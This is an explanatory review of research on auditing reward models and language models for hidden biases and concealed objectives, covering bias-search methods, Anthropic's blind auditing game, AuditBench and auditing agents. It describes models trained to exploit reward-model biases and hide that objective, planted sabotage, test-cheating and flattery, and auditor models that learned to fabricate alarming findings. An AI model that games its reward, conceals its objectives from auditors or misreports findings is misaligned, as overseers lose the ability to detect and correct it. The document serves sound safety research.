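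### An evolutionary search

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built such a search around counterfactual pairs in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. For an attribute A, they measure R(A), its average effect on the reward model's score, and J(A), the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half.

By their definition, an attribute is a bias if the reward model prefers it (R(A) > 0) and the judge disprefers it (J(A) < 0.5). The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for people, who would cost too much to consult at every step.

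The team searched separately within 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or brainstorming TikTok videos, because a scorer may reward a feature in only one setting. Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model they audited, rewarded bold text but not lists on a broad mix of prompts. It rewarded both on requests for how-to guides.

For each topic, language models write the prompts, six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes attributes that might explain the ranking. Its instructions don't mention reward models, since that might lead it to repeat biases described in its training data. The team also reverses the scores, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst and the language model looks for faults in them.

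After merging similar proposals, the team has 64 candidate attributes. GPT-5-mini adds each attribute to a batch of answers, and the team measures R(A) and J(A). The algorithm discards the weakest candidates and keeps 16 of those nearest the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model writes four variations on each of the 16, and the variations go through the same test. Over five rounds, the team tests 320 attributes per topic.

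The researchers test the last ten candidates on prompts that the search hasn't used, with edits by three rewriters from different companies. A candidate passes if both effects are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates in the test. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything people wouldn't consider undesirable. In a final test on a third set of prompts, the effects have to hold for at least two of the three rewriters. The researchers rely on this agreement instead of rewriting twice, so a side effect that all three rewriters share could still pass.

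### What it found in Skywork-V2-8B

Skywork-V2-8B was the top reward model on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of those candidates passed the final test. The 17 included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and, when someone asks for help with cheating, telling them which mistakes get people caught.

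Seven of the 17 candidates failed the final test after all had passed the previous one. The final threshold was stricter, but some failures are to be expected in any search that picks the largest effects out of hundreds, because some of those effects are large by luck. A fresh test set therefore matters more here than in an audit of five suspected criteria.

The most surprising find was that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between the words. It came from the topic of political opinions, where one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo. The first proposal in this line was about typos, and the variations led away from it:

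| Round | Attribute | Effect on score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two versions lowered the reward model's score, so a search that kept only candidates that raised it would have dropped them. They survived because the judge rated them so poorly that few candidates had both a higher score and a worse rating. Without that typo, or with a stricter filter, the search would probably have missed the spacing bias. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spacing on the other topics, it raised scores on most, but not all, of those that called for conversational text.

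Five of the 17 attributes, including triple spaces, appeared in none of the sampled answers, so an auditor comparing winners with losers in those samples could not have found them. The team also used sparse autoencoders to look for undesirable features, and reports that its first attempts were less fruitful.

The second case concerns invented facts. On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search proposed adding a short, uncited quotation from a named official. In one pair, the original answer says only that it can't provide information about a newspaper's publication history. The edited version adds that the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", called the story false. Suspecting a wider problem, the researchers wrote their own attribute: include specific false details about the event. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds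 to a 93% preference under Bradley–Terry, but the judge preferred the answers with these details only 15.6% of the time.

Some other candidates are less certain. Several of the paper's example pairs start from a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and the edit adds a sentence. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, but one sentence can triple the length of such an answer. The reward model may simply score longer refusals higher. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would test this.

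### Would it have found a known bias?

To see what their search might overlook, Wang and colleagues planted biases for opening with a word like "Sure", for section headers and for lists. They used one reward model in both roles, adding a fixed bonus for the attribute in one role and subtracting it in the other. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. They tested whether the language model that proposes candidates would name the planted attribute.

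The language model often proposed the planted attribute, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But if its proposals hardly depend on how clearly the scores point to an attribute, it may be listing whatever stands out in the answers, and all three attributes are familiar chatbot quirks. A harder test would be to plant an unusual preference, such as one for answers that mention a weekday.

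How common the attribute was mattered much more. The search worked best when some of the sampled answers had the attribute and others didn't, because a language model can only identify differences that appear in its samples. In the running example, half of the outputs are bold, so a set of four answers includes both bold and plain ones 87.5% of the time. If only 1% were bold, this would happen about 4% of the time.

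The team ran each condition only ten times, so even ten successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%. The test also covers only the first step, whereas the spacing bias emerged through later variations. Nobody has measured how reliably those variations find attributes that no sample contains.

The team also tested whether generating variations works better than spending the same budget on a single large batch of ideas. They compared three searches of 320 attributes each: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round. The five-round search found the most and strongest biases, after a discount for near-duplicates, and the single-round search found the least. Each search ran only once, and only six topics produced any result, so this is tentative evidence for evolving ideas over several rounds.

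A study of a different kind of model gives better evidence that an open search can recover known biases. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched the decisions of seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions for influences that the models' written reasoning never mentioned. The search found effects of gender, race, religion and ethnicity that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as new influences, including fluency in Spanish and formality of writing.

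### Using people's choices as the reference

He and colleagues also search without a list, but they use human labels instead of the judge used in the evolutionary search. Their trained explainer, RewardExplainer, reads 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model and proposes reasons for each ranking. A reason counts as a possible bias only if people preferred the answer the reward model ranked lower and the reason passes a test in which the team adds the behaviour to one answer and removes it from the other.

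For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this yielded six biases: padding, language that sounds polished and expert, assertive wording, repeating the user's own details back to them, broadening the answer beyond the question, and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty. An example of assertive wording is telling a user that they "should" expect 70% accuracy rather than that they "can".

The six biases are more specific than "length" or "confidence", but less independent of earlier lists than they seem. The prompt for generating explanations gives examples of shortcuts to look for, including unnecessary length, prestige language, confidence and validation, and at least three of the six biases closely match one of these examples. About a fifth of the explainer's training pairs came from data sets of known reward-model exploits.

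Having only 50 pairs limits the audit more. If a reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of them, only 12 or 13 pairs could reveal a bias, and some of those disagreements would be labelling mistakes. Triple spacing would never appear in the pairs, because no one writes that way.

He and colleagues went on to test whether the discovered biases could help to repair the scorers. They added each bias to rejected answers from an existing preference data set, checked that the preferred answer was still better, and retrained the reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. A control model trained on ordinary pairs alone, with the same total. These are the accuracies on two benchmarks of resistance to superficial cues:

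| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

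The two older models improved by 2.5 to 5.3 points more than their controls, but on RewardHackBench ordinary pairs alone produced most of the gain. The newer Skywork model beat its control by less than half a point on either benchmark, which is too little to count as an improvement, and scored 1.2 points lower than the control on a test of general ability. So the repair works on scorers with a lot to correct. These results don't establish that discovery was necessary, because nobody trained a comparison model on pairs built from a standard list of criteria (length, formatting and confidence).

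### Searching for patterns that code can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each suspected pattern as a line of code that is either true or false of a text, such as whether it has more than 300 words. A computer can then check every example without calling the model again. The pipeline keeps a pattern if its association with a label is significant after correcting for the number of patterns tested, and also holds on held-out data.

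They ran this on RewardBench 2, separately for each of its six kinds of question. They measured a pattern's strength as an odds ratio, which is the odds that an answer with the pattern is the preferred one, divided by the same odds for answers without it. The odds ratio was 25.5 for apologetic language on safety questions, 22.7 for an offer to solve the problem step by step on maths questions, and 2.8 for section headers on factual questions.

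The paper presents several of these as known reward-model biases, found without anyone asking for them. But the prompt included text length as an example of a pattern, and the length result is the opposite of the known bias, which favours long answers. On questions about staying on topic, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected. On safety questions, an apology often accompanies a refusal, which may be what the benchmark's designers wanted to reward.

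The larger gap is that this experiment involved no reward model. It found patterns in the benchmark's labels, which a scorer may or may not use. In their main experiments, on small text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava did test whether models used the patterns, by editing them out and measuring the effect. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio had no detectable effect on either of two models, although only 27 edited pairs tested it. One model used all nine of the other patterns, and the second used six.

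The search is also limited to patterns that code can describe. Code can easily detect triple spaces, but it can't recognise an invented quotation. On questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, and the researchers say they can't tell whether there was no pattern to find or whether code couldn't describe it.

### The judge has biases too

The evolutionary search finds attributes on which two models disagree. Wang and colleagues note that the same method could compare any two models, even when neither is strictly better. We can call a disagreement a bias of the reward model only if we trust the judge.

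One way the judge can be wrong about an attribute is to disprefer something that is fine. One of the 17 candidates was a suggestion that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, and another was a short checklist for reporting wrongdoing to the police. A designer could well have wanted either. The researchers' manual check is meant to catch such cases, but people can evidently disagree about them.

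The second error is harder to catch. If the judge shares the reward model's bias, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards the attribute before any person sees it. For example, the AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favoured flattery much more than people did. A search with one of those judges would discard flattery, however strongly the reward model favoured it. The team expects the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and shares human values. That is plausible for triple spacing but doubtful for traits that language models in general favour, which a pipeline full of language models is also most likely to amplify.

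One way round this is to use questions with a right answer, as Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) did in *BiasScope*, a search for the biases of AI judges. They start with seven known biases and have a large language model work them into wrong answers. When the judge being tested picks one of these answers, they ask it to explain its choice at length, and the large model checks the explanations for signs of new biases. They accept a new bias if adding it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, makes the judge err more often.

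This search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, but the counts are probably too high. An attribute passes if the error rate rises at all, so one with no real effect would pass nearly half the time. The rewritten answers were also longer, which may have raised the error rate too. On a second benchmark, they raised one judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut them back to their original length. Cutting an answer short also makes it less convincing, so length may not explain the whole difference, but only a small part of the increase is clearly due to the biases themselves.

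Right answers also exist only for some questions, and many unintended criteria, such as a preference for ending with "Hope this helps!", never make an answer wrong. For those, people remain the best reference, and the number of ratings needed depends on when they are asked. With three people rating 100 pairs per attribute, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, testing the 17 candidates would take 5,100 ratings, while testing all 320 attributes in one topic would take 96,000. A compromise is to have people rate the candidates and a random sample of the attributes that both the reward model and the judge favored. If people dislike a tenth of that sample, the judge has wrongly screened out about a tenth of the discarded attributes.

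### Special cases, and text that no model writes

An audit may find a real preference but describe it too narrowly. The preference for uncited quotations was a special case of a preference for invented detail, which the researchers discovered only by reading the pairs and testing a broader attribute. A developer who had penalised only quotations would have left the larger bias in place. Two more of the 17 candidates, both for questions about the model's consciousness, are the addition of technical glosses in brackets and the use of cognitive psychology vocabulary. Both may reflect a single preference for technical language, similar to the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

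A bias can be real but harmless if the model in training never produces the text that would trigger it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. At the optimum of reinforcement learning, an attribute that adds r points to the reward multiplies the odds of an answer having it by exp(r/β). With β = 0.1, the 0.41 points for triple spacing multiply the odds by 60. If the reference model used triple spacing in one answer in a hundred million, the trained model would use it in fewer than one in a million. But another of the 17 candidates, claiming to have run a search and reporting what it found, already appeared in 14.8% of the sampled answers on its topic. The same 0.41 points would raise that to 91%.

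So an auditor with limited time should rank findings by how often the model already shows the behavior, as well as by the size of the effect. Rare behaviors are still worth recording because a later pipeline may use the same reward model to filter text from other sources, and badly formatted web pages contain strange spacing.

### Measuring what a search misses

The search found no bias in 13 of the 20 topics, which could mean that those topics have none or that the search missed it. Wang and colleagues conclude from their recall test that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, but the test used only three familiar attributes, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

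A stronger test would plant biases in a real reward model and have someone who doesn't know what was planted run the whole search, with the ordinary judge and all the rounds of variation. The planted attributes should range from common to absent in the samples, and some should be attributes no one has reported in a reward model. The test would give a detection rate for each kind. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers something similar for audits of a finished model. It releases a model that exploits reward-model biases while concealing that it does.

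If an auditor has a list of real biases, they can check whether the search finds them. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with a data set of toxic comments in which annotators had marked eight demographic groups. Their search, which did not use those marks, recovered terms for six of the groups and missed "male" and "female".

A search that no longer turns up anything new may still have missed some criteria. Lai and colleagues' count of biases levelled off over four rounds on a fixed data set, but this showed only that the search had exhausted those examples. When they gave a single round four times as much data, it found 27 biases in one judge instead of 12, and 21 in another instead of 11.

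Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. An auditor can do the same with two searches. If one finds 10 biases and the other 12, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 10 × 12 / 4 = 30. Together the searches found 18, so about 12 are still missing. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two language models reading the same samples would tend to find the same biases, which makes the estimate too low, so it is better to pair searches that work differently.

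Something close to this has already happened by accident. Fein and colleagues tested the same Skywork model for biases they already suspected, and their findings on wordiness, expressions of doubt, answer order and agreement with the user hardly overlap with the 17 candidates from the evolutionary search. The two teams used very different prompts, so the overlap shouldn't be used to estimate how many biases remain, but it is small enough to suggest that many of this model's biases are still unknown.

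## How audits perform when the true objective is known

Nobody can say what share of a real scorer's biases an audit has found, because nobody has the complete list. Researchers therefore test audits by planting an objective and seeing whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Most of these tests plant the objective in a finished model and ask auditors to investigate it. The main dispute is whether success on easy cases carries over to hidden ones. An auditor who notices that a model flatters everyone might still miss one that favours a single country only when the subject is foreign policy.

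### A model trained to please reward models

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic invented 52 biases that reward models might have. For example, reward models supposedly scored recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and scored answers lower for telling users to see a doctor. A language model wrote paper abstracts, company memos, a food blog and other documents that treated the biases as fact and attributed their discovery to an imaginary Oxford study. Training Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents taught it about the biases but didn't yet make it exploit them.

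The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52, first with examples and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases. The other five never earned reward. One of the 47 was a heavy penalty for admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. The team also included hostile questions in the training prompts, so the model learned not to reveal its objective.

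The team wanted a model that would do whatever it believed reward models favoured, but a model that exploits 47 biases might simply have learned 47 separate habits. They ran two tests to tell the difference. In the first, the model exploited the five unrewarded biases substantially more often after the reward training than before it. In the second, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a fondness for blocks of code. When the team asked about a different article, the model sometimes put its answer in a needless code block. To rule out general suggestibility, they subtracted the effect of similar articles about the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians. The remaining effect was near zero before the reward training and rose throughout it. Models that had never read the documents showed much less of this behaviour, so the model's beliefs about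 reward models evidently mattered.

### The blind game

Four teams who did not know how the model was trained then investigated it. After an open-ended phase, they had to explain why the model tended to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five unrewarded biases. To win, a team had to trace this quirk to the model's beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the biases.

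| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights (unused) and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Not found | Over 14 | Over 70 |

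On the first team, one researcher ran the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" through the model to see which features became active. After looking through almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. The second team first catalogued odd behaviours, then found a similar feature by running a list of them through the model.

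The third team used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. They opened with what looked like a private planning note, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. Before they could search the data for those terms, they found the relevant documents by searching for an invented name that kept recurring in them.

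The three teams that received the pretraining text all won by finding the documents, which made up 0.01% of it. The fourth team, which came from outside Anthropic, did not have that text and identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that training had rewarded each quirk directly. The model would list all 52 biases if asked about the Oxford study, but the team had no reason to ask about it.

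The game established that a concealed objective can be found, and that finding it by questioning the model isn't trivial. Three of the four teams succeeded, but the teams differed in size and background as well as access, so the result isn't a reliable success rate and doesn't show how much each kind of access helps.

### What each technique needed

After the game, Anthropic's researchers compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer.

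| Technique | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Training data | Worked for "AI model", but usually failed for descriptions of a bias |
| Search by meaning | Training data | Often worked from a description of a bias, but usually failed from an example |
| Prefilling the answer | Prompts and control of the answer's opening | 11% of answers to one prompt mentioned reward models or training on human feedback |
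| Sampling other voices | Prompts outside the usual chat format | Revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples as the user and 11.4% as a narrator |
| Features active on a chosen text | Internals and training data | Worked from both descriptions and examples |
| Features that cause a behaviour | Internals, training data and an example | Worked, but only with settings that weren't obvious in advance |
| Features active where the assistant's turn begins | Internals and training data | 2 of the 83 most consistently active features concerned reward-model biases |
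| Adding random noise to internal activity | Internals | Revealed the objective less than 1% of the time |

Prefilling and sampling other voices were the only methods that worked without access to the training data or the model's internals. Both may have benefited from the documents, which stated the objective plainly. Even with an empty prompt, the model produced information about the biases 2.4% of the time.

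The successful feature techniques used training data as well as model internals, because people work out what a feature means by reading the training text that activates it most. When Marks and colleagues used the fastest team's sentence as a search query, a small open embedding model ranked one of the planted documents 20th without access to the model under audit, so plain search could have replaced that team's winning step. Features did better than text search when the auditor had only an example, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate. Text search would look for documents about recipes, but the feature connected the recipe with documents about reward models.

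### Harder targets

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents, and the model again exploited biases that training had never rewarded. They then gave it more training in concealment against an automated questioner, until confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner knew the secret or prefilled the answers. Sampling other voices, the other technique that needed only prompts, also stopped working.

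The one remaining internal clue was a feature in a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the planted documents. The feature activated where the model exploited a bias, for instance by quoting a country's population or recommending a film. It also activated on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might well have overlooked it. Nobody ran a blind game on this model to test this.

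Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the original game to an AI agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so these figures may be too high.

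In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, cheating on programming tests and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training it on transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, the stricter of which penalised examples of confessing. These combinations gave 56 models. They report that the stricter method cut confessions from about 51% to 2% in the models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% in those trained on transcripts.

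An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many openings of ordinary text for the investigated model to continue.

Success rates varied widely between target models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on transcripts with the stricter kind. On those harder models, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

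On this evidence, success on easy targets mostly doesn't carry over to harder ones. The best tool still succeeded 82.6% of the time on document-trained models after the stricter training, probably because a model trained on a document can continue it even when it doesn't confess in conversation. But few unintended criteria come with documents describing them, and the one behind OpenAI's goblins certainly didn't, so the transcript-trained models are a better guide to what an auditor would face.

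Even the 22.2% success rate may overstate the agent's ability, because it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The agent in the experiment didn't have the list, but it could still raise its score by guessing widely.

The agent also missed behaviours even when it had evidence of them. For the model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agent asked general questions about puzzles. Tools could also distract it. With Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for probing models in long conversations, the agent identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60, although it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17.

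*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes *AuditBench* as showing that production auditing systems "largely fail" against targets hardened in this way. The low success rates support the general point, but the agent was deliberately minimal and wasn't the one Anthropic uses internally. Petri ran with its default scenarios, which mostly concern sabotage. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the best audits a company could run.

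### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* has something planted in it, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor wrongly accuses a harmless one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal the sabotage. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.

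The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among roughly 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Evidence of an unintended criterion that affects only one kind of prompt could easily get lost in the same way.

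Rosu and Wang tried to produce better auditors by training Haiku 4.5 with reinforcement learning. The auditors investigated models that had a hidden behaviour in their system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The first reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, and the second was a pass or fail on targets with a planted behaviour. With both rewards, the training pipeline reinforced behaviour that Rosu and Wang hadn't intended, and the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

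A third reward, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same target, worked better. Half of each training batch used targets with nothing planted, to discourage false alarms. The trained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as Opus 4.6's. Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying how it framed a scenario and comparing the responses, instead of pressing the target to confess. Its skills also transferred to the fine-tuned models in *AuditBench*.

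An audit with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that language models auditing for backdoors (hidden behaviours planted by an attacker) had a precision of only 4.5%, even after repeated improvements to their prompts. About 21 of every 22 cases they flagged were false alarms.

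Precision depends heavily on how common bad cases are. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 0.4% of the good ones. If half of all cases are bad, 99.6% of the auditor's flags are right, but that falls to 18% if only one case in a thousand is bad. The evolutionary search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B confirmed only about one for every 640 attributes it tested. An auditor who proposes criteria freely therefore needs a strict test for each one, even if nearly every scorer has some unintended criteria.

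### Too vivid or too well hidden

Planted objectives supply a known answer, but planting can leave traces that ordinary training doesn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 planted models with that of the models they came from, using the first five tokens of 10,000 random web passages unrelated to the planted subject. Translating the average difference into words often yielded terms for that subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one of the words was "Culinary".

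An agent with access to these traces did more than twice as well as chat-only agents at identifying the broad objective, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to training examples that all share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted objective too. A preference that develops during broad training may leave no such traces, so an interpretability tool that does well on models with planted objectives could miss it.

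Planting can also make an objective artificially hard to find. Researchers call a model deliberately altered in this way a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined one published set whose models answered yes or no according to a hidden rule about buying cars. The training had damaged some of them so much that they gave no explanation when asked for one, which left auditors with less evidence. In a second set, of 19 models, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so testing such a tool on damaged models could make it look worse than it is.

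Their remedy is to average the planted model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

The planted behaviour is at full strength at q = 1 and absent at q = 0. At values in between, the model behaves more naturally than at q = 1 but shows the planted behaviour less. Auditors could also use q to measure a method's sensitivity. A method that finds an objective at q = 1 may miss it at q = 0.5, and the value of q at which it fails is more informative than a single success.

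A model trained extensively not to confess its objective is also, in one respect, harder to audit than most models with unintended objectives. Nobody trained ChatGPT to deny liking goblins, for example. But a scorer that penalizes any admission of a flaw could teach a model concealment without anyone planning it, so auditors can't assume that models will be as open about every naturally arising objective as ChatGPT was about goblins.

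These differences make failures more informative than successes, provided that the model with the planted objective otherwise works normally. A method that can't find an obvious, unconcealed objective is unlikely to find a subtle one, but a successful method may have relied on a document or an internal trace that a real pipeline wouldn't contain.

### A test of all four approaches

The audits above investigated trained models, which is a different task from auditing the scorers that trained them. In Anthropic's game, the simulated reward model had 47 biases and the trained model exploited 52. An auditor who attributed all 52 to the reward model would have been wrong about five. An auditor who tested the reward model with edited answers could have found that it didn't have those five biases, but wouldn't have learned that the trained model would exploit them anyway.

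The game didn't allow that comparison. Teams couldn't query the simulated reward model, and their reinforcement learning data contained only the highest-scoring quarter of the outputs. They therefore couldn't use two of the four approaches, comparing selected with rejected outputs and rescoring edited ones.

A fair comparison would start by retraining an open reward model to have about ten planted criteria. The criteria have to be in its weights because auditors reading its internals could not find a bonus added to the score afterwards. The features they reward should range from common in the candidate pool to absent from it. The developers would also add a length penalty outside the reward model and ensure that an unrewarded "hitchhiker" trait accompanies correct answers. They would then train a language model in this pipeline and keep every output and score.

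Four groups of auditors would each get a different kind of access: the logs, queries to the reward model, the reward model's weights, or the trained model with its reference model. A fifth group would get everything. All five would have the same time and computing budget. They would also audit a control pipeline with no planted criteria, without being told which pipeline was the control. They would report each criterion they found, its direction, and the part of the pipeline responsible.

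Grading would have to allow for biases the reward model already had. For each reported criterion, the graders could make counterfactual pairs and score them with the versions of the reward model from before and after the planting. If an effect appears only in the later version, the planting probably caused it, and if it appears in both versions, the auditors have found a natural bias. A report with no effect in either version counts as a false alarm unless it correctly identifies the length penalty. Attributing the hitchhiker trait to the reward model would also count as a false alarm.

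One team per approach wouldn't be enough. Even with 20 independent trials, a method that succeeded in 10 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73% for its success rate. AI agents could run most of the trials, with a few human teams to check that the agents' results are a reasonable guide to human results. The trials should also cover several pipelines with different planted criteria, since 20 audits of the same pipeline would mostly measure how hard that pipeline is to audit.
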